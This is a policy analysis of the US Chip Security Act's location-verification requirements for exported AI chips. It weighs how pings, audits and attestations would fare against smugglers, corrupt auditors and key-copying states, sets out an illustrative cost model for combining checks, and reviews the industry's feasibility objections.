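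The 2026 texts also change what triggers a report. Under the 2025 drafts, a licence holder had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with. A chip that stopped responding might not count, because that alone isn't clear evidence of any of these. The 2026 texts instead refer to cases where, after a reasonable time for repairs, a check fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a "destination of concern". This is an improvement because it covers chips that stop responding. But it no longer clearly covers a chip that a Malaysian buyer passes to an unapproved user in the same city, since Malaysia is not automatically a destination of concern.

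If the president signed the June text on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress on possible mechanisms by 29 July 2027 and propose a rule by 27 September. Officials would then have 95 days to collect comments, answer them and revise the rule before the final version was due at the end of the year. Exporters might have to comply as soon as it appeared. A rushed rule would probably favour whatever exporters already do. Stronger measures might not apply until the end of 2030, because the study of improvements would be due at the end of 2028 and Commerce could then take two more years to require any.

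That study would have to estimate the cost of defeating the checks at scale, which Commerce needs to know before it writes the first rule. The June text does not prevent officials from asking hackers and hardware laboratories to attack a few hundred chips during the first 210 days.

The May 2025 bill also called for a study of workload verification, which checks what jobs a chip runs. The July redraft dropped that study, along with the study of ways to alter illicitly acquired chips. The Chip Security Act would therefore do little about Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill attached to the defence package, has provisions against this kind of remote access, according to Eastland.

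In the 2025 drafts and the June text, the Act's kill-switch clause only prevents anyone from reading the Act as directing Commerce to require a kill switch, or a geofence that limits where a chip will work. The June text also preserves the department's other enforcement powers. Supporters tend to overstate the clause, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Commerce would have no duty to require a kill switch and probably wouldn't want to, but the Act would need different wording to give chip owners a firm prohibition.

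### Three attackers

Suppose a reseller shows forged papers for a data centre in Taiwan but sends the servers to China, as prosecutors say Flying Tiger did. Ping-based checks should expose the reseller if the chips have a deadline for their first reply, because a strict rule would require a report on any chip that missed the deadline or replied too slowly. An audit would also expose the reseller if it counted the chips after delivery. The June text refers to audits or inventories at the buyer's approved destination, which fits a visit after delivery better than the early inspection in Taiwan.

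Attestations are a weaker defence against forgery. A US-headquartered company that attests to its own chips must keep secure control of their operation, repair and disposal. Repair and disposal are useful additions to the 2025 drafts because they make it harder to falsely report chips as scrapped. The June text also accepts attestations from any other body Commerce considers reliable, but its control requirements, as written, mention only US-headquartered companies. A well-connected reseller might therefore try to get onto the list of reliable bodies, which could be easier than forging papers for every sale.

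None of this helps much if the reseller buys the chips inside the United States, as Hao Global did in the Houston case. The requirement begins at export, and the June text exempts chips that stay in the country. A smuggler who hides an export won't register the chips for location checks. Chipmakers could include the software with every chip they sell, but a registry would also need to list domestic buyers so that someone would notice if their chips stopped responding to location checks.

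Pings should still catch an operator who has bribed his auditor if he moves the chips, because pings don't depend on the auditor. He would probably try to avoid them by claiming that his site can't connect to the internet and asking for audits instead. If operators may choose their own mechanism, dishonest ones will choose the check they know how to beat. Commerce should choose the mechanism itself, and should also choose the auditor for any site it excuses from pings.

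A state that can extract keys could pass the ping test by copying a chip's key to a cheap computer at the declared site. Against such a state, a physical audit is the best of the accepted mechanisms, provided that the auditor does more than ask for a signature, which the cheap computer could also produce. The auditor could pick a server at random, disconnect it from every network and give it a large calculation that only working AI chips could finish in time. An empty case or a computer with only the copied key would fail this test.

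Attestation may also help against a state, because the state's laboratory needs each chip for long enough to extract its key. If a large US cloud company guards the chips and supervises every repair, the state has to recruit the company's staff before it can start extracting keys. This protection comes from the company's control of the building, and its signed statement adds little by itself. One corrupt repair manager could undo much of the protection.

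No single accepted mechanism is enough against all three attackers. But to defeat both pings and random audits by an independent auditor, an operator would need both a laboratory that can copy keys and a corrupt auditor. The 2025 drafts accepted "various other mechanisms", and the June text adds "or combinations of mechanisms". Commerce could use that wording to require both checks. It could also require them selectively, because the June text allows requirements to vary by region and by company.

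### Cheap checks that lead to costly ones

Requiring every check everywhere would be expensive. Avellar, in her report for the think tank IAPS, looks for methods that BIS could introduce within about a year without hiring many more people. She would use pings for routine checks and follow up odd results with a video inspection or a visit. Visits would go mainly to high-risk exports. She argues that a check can be worth having even if a smuggler can evade it, as long as evading it is costly enough.

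Before a sale, exporters could search company records for hidden owners and compare the buyer's stated use with its actual business. If a logistics firm ordered 2,000 AI chips for "weather research", for example, the exporter would have reason to call and ask about the order. These checks can't show where the chips go after the sale, but they can help BIS decide which sites to watch most closely.

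How the later checks are combined makes a large difference. Suppose there are 200 data centres, a visit costs $20,000 and a video inspection costs $1,000. Each quarter, pings flag ten sites, which include 90% of diversions and some innocent sites. Video inspections detect 70% of the diversions they examine, and visits detect 95%. These figures are all invented, and the example assumes that errors are independent and excludes the cost of the landmarks.

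| Plan | Cost per year | Diversions found each quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Visit all 200 sites every quarter | $16 million | 95% |
| Visit every site that pings flag | $800,000 | 86% |
| Inspect flagged sites by video, then visit about a quarter of them | $240,000 | 60% |

The second plan costs a twentieth as much as visiting everyone and finds nearly as many diversions. The third saves another $560,000 but lets far more diversions through, because a diversion has to be noticed at all three stages:

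$$0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.95 \approx 0.6.$$

Video would be more useful for deciding which sites to visit first than for deciding whether to visit them. An auditor who saw an empty rack on camera could send someone the next day, while a site with a reassuring video would still be visited, but after the others.

The second plan still has a serious gap, because a state with copied keys would never trigger a flag and inspectors would never visit. Adding 20 random visits a year would cost another $400,000 and give each site a 10% chance of a visit. If BIS limited those visits to the 40 riskiest sites, the chance at each would rise to 50%. A state might accept even that risk for one building, but it would struggle to hide chips at ten of those sites for long.

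The extra money in the Act may not cover inspections abroad. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March text would require the equivalent of ten more full-time BIS employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. It expects them to write regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, but does not list such inspections among their tasks. The office also expects very few additional people and companies to face penalties, which does not suggest a large increase in enforcement.

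Avellar would have exporters or accredited auditors do much of the checking, but BIS has not yet set up an accreditation system. Until it does, exporters would presumably run the pings and inspect their own customers, which would create the conflict of interest that prosecutors describe in Taiwan. BIS could reduce this problem by sending its few officers to sites that exporters have recently cleared, since a salesperson who expected an officer to follow would take a bigger risk by clearing a site where the chips were missing.

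### Is the mandate feasible?

The industry's main objection is that Congress would be requiring companies to use technology that might not work. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (3 March 2026), John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that rushing to require costly, unproven features could undermine trust in American chips around the world. Nvidia is a member of the association.

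The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. It quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". It also accuses trade associations of circular reasoning, because they oppose deploying the technology until it has been validated at global scale, which would require deploying it.

Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia, if accurate, would undercut the association's position. He told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives reacted to the bill's tracking measures with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm it. Foster is also a cosponsor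 of the Act, so his word alone is not strong evidence. Nvidia's decision, eighteen days after the interview, to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States is more persuasive.

The association's word "infeasible" now looks too strong, at least for Nvidia's recent chips, but "untested" is still fair when it comes to deliberate attacks. A prototype can show that chips respond correctly when nobody interferes with them, and Fleet Intelligence can show that the software runs on thousands of chips, but neither shows what happens when an operator has a month and a million dollars to defeat it. The supporters' argument about circular reasoning doesn't answer this, because someone could hire a team to attack the software without first deploying it worldwide. The bill's Senate sponsor, Tom Cotton, was more careful. In a March 2026 letter released by his office, he accepted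 that "no tool is foolproof" but argued that smugglers' past methods called for new tools.

The complaint about "on-chip mechanisms" applies more to the original bill than to the later texts. Since July 2025 the drafts have allowed audits and company statements, neither of which needs a new function in the chip, and the June text would not direct Commerce to demand physical changes to hardware. These changes make the mandate easier to meet, but they leave out the new chip hardware that would best resist a state attacker.

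China's reaction to the H20 makes Neuffer's warning about trust harder to dismiss. Supporters reply that reliable checks would let Washington approve more sales to friendly countries. The June text calls for Commerce to recommend where it could relax controls for chips with these checks, but does not require it to relax any. A buyer in Malaysia would therefore accept tracking immediately in return for access that might never come. The buyer would have a stronger reason to cooperate if the rule promised faster licences to sites that passed their checks.

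Exporters may also argue about timing, because the first requirement covers only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. Nvidia will struggle to argue that its own location software was infeasible, but a company with older or different chips might have a better case. If a stronger method became practical in mid-2027, Commerce could require it only in the later round of requirements, which it may never impose.
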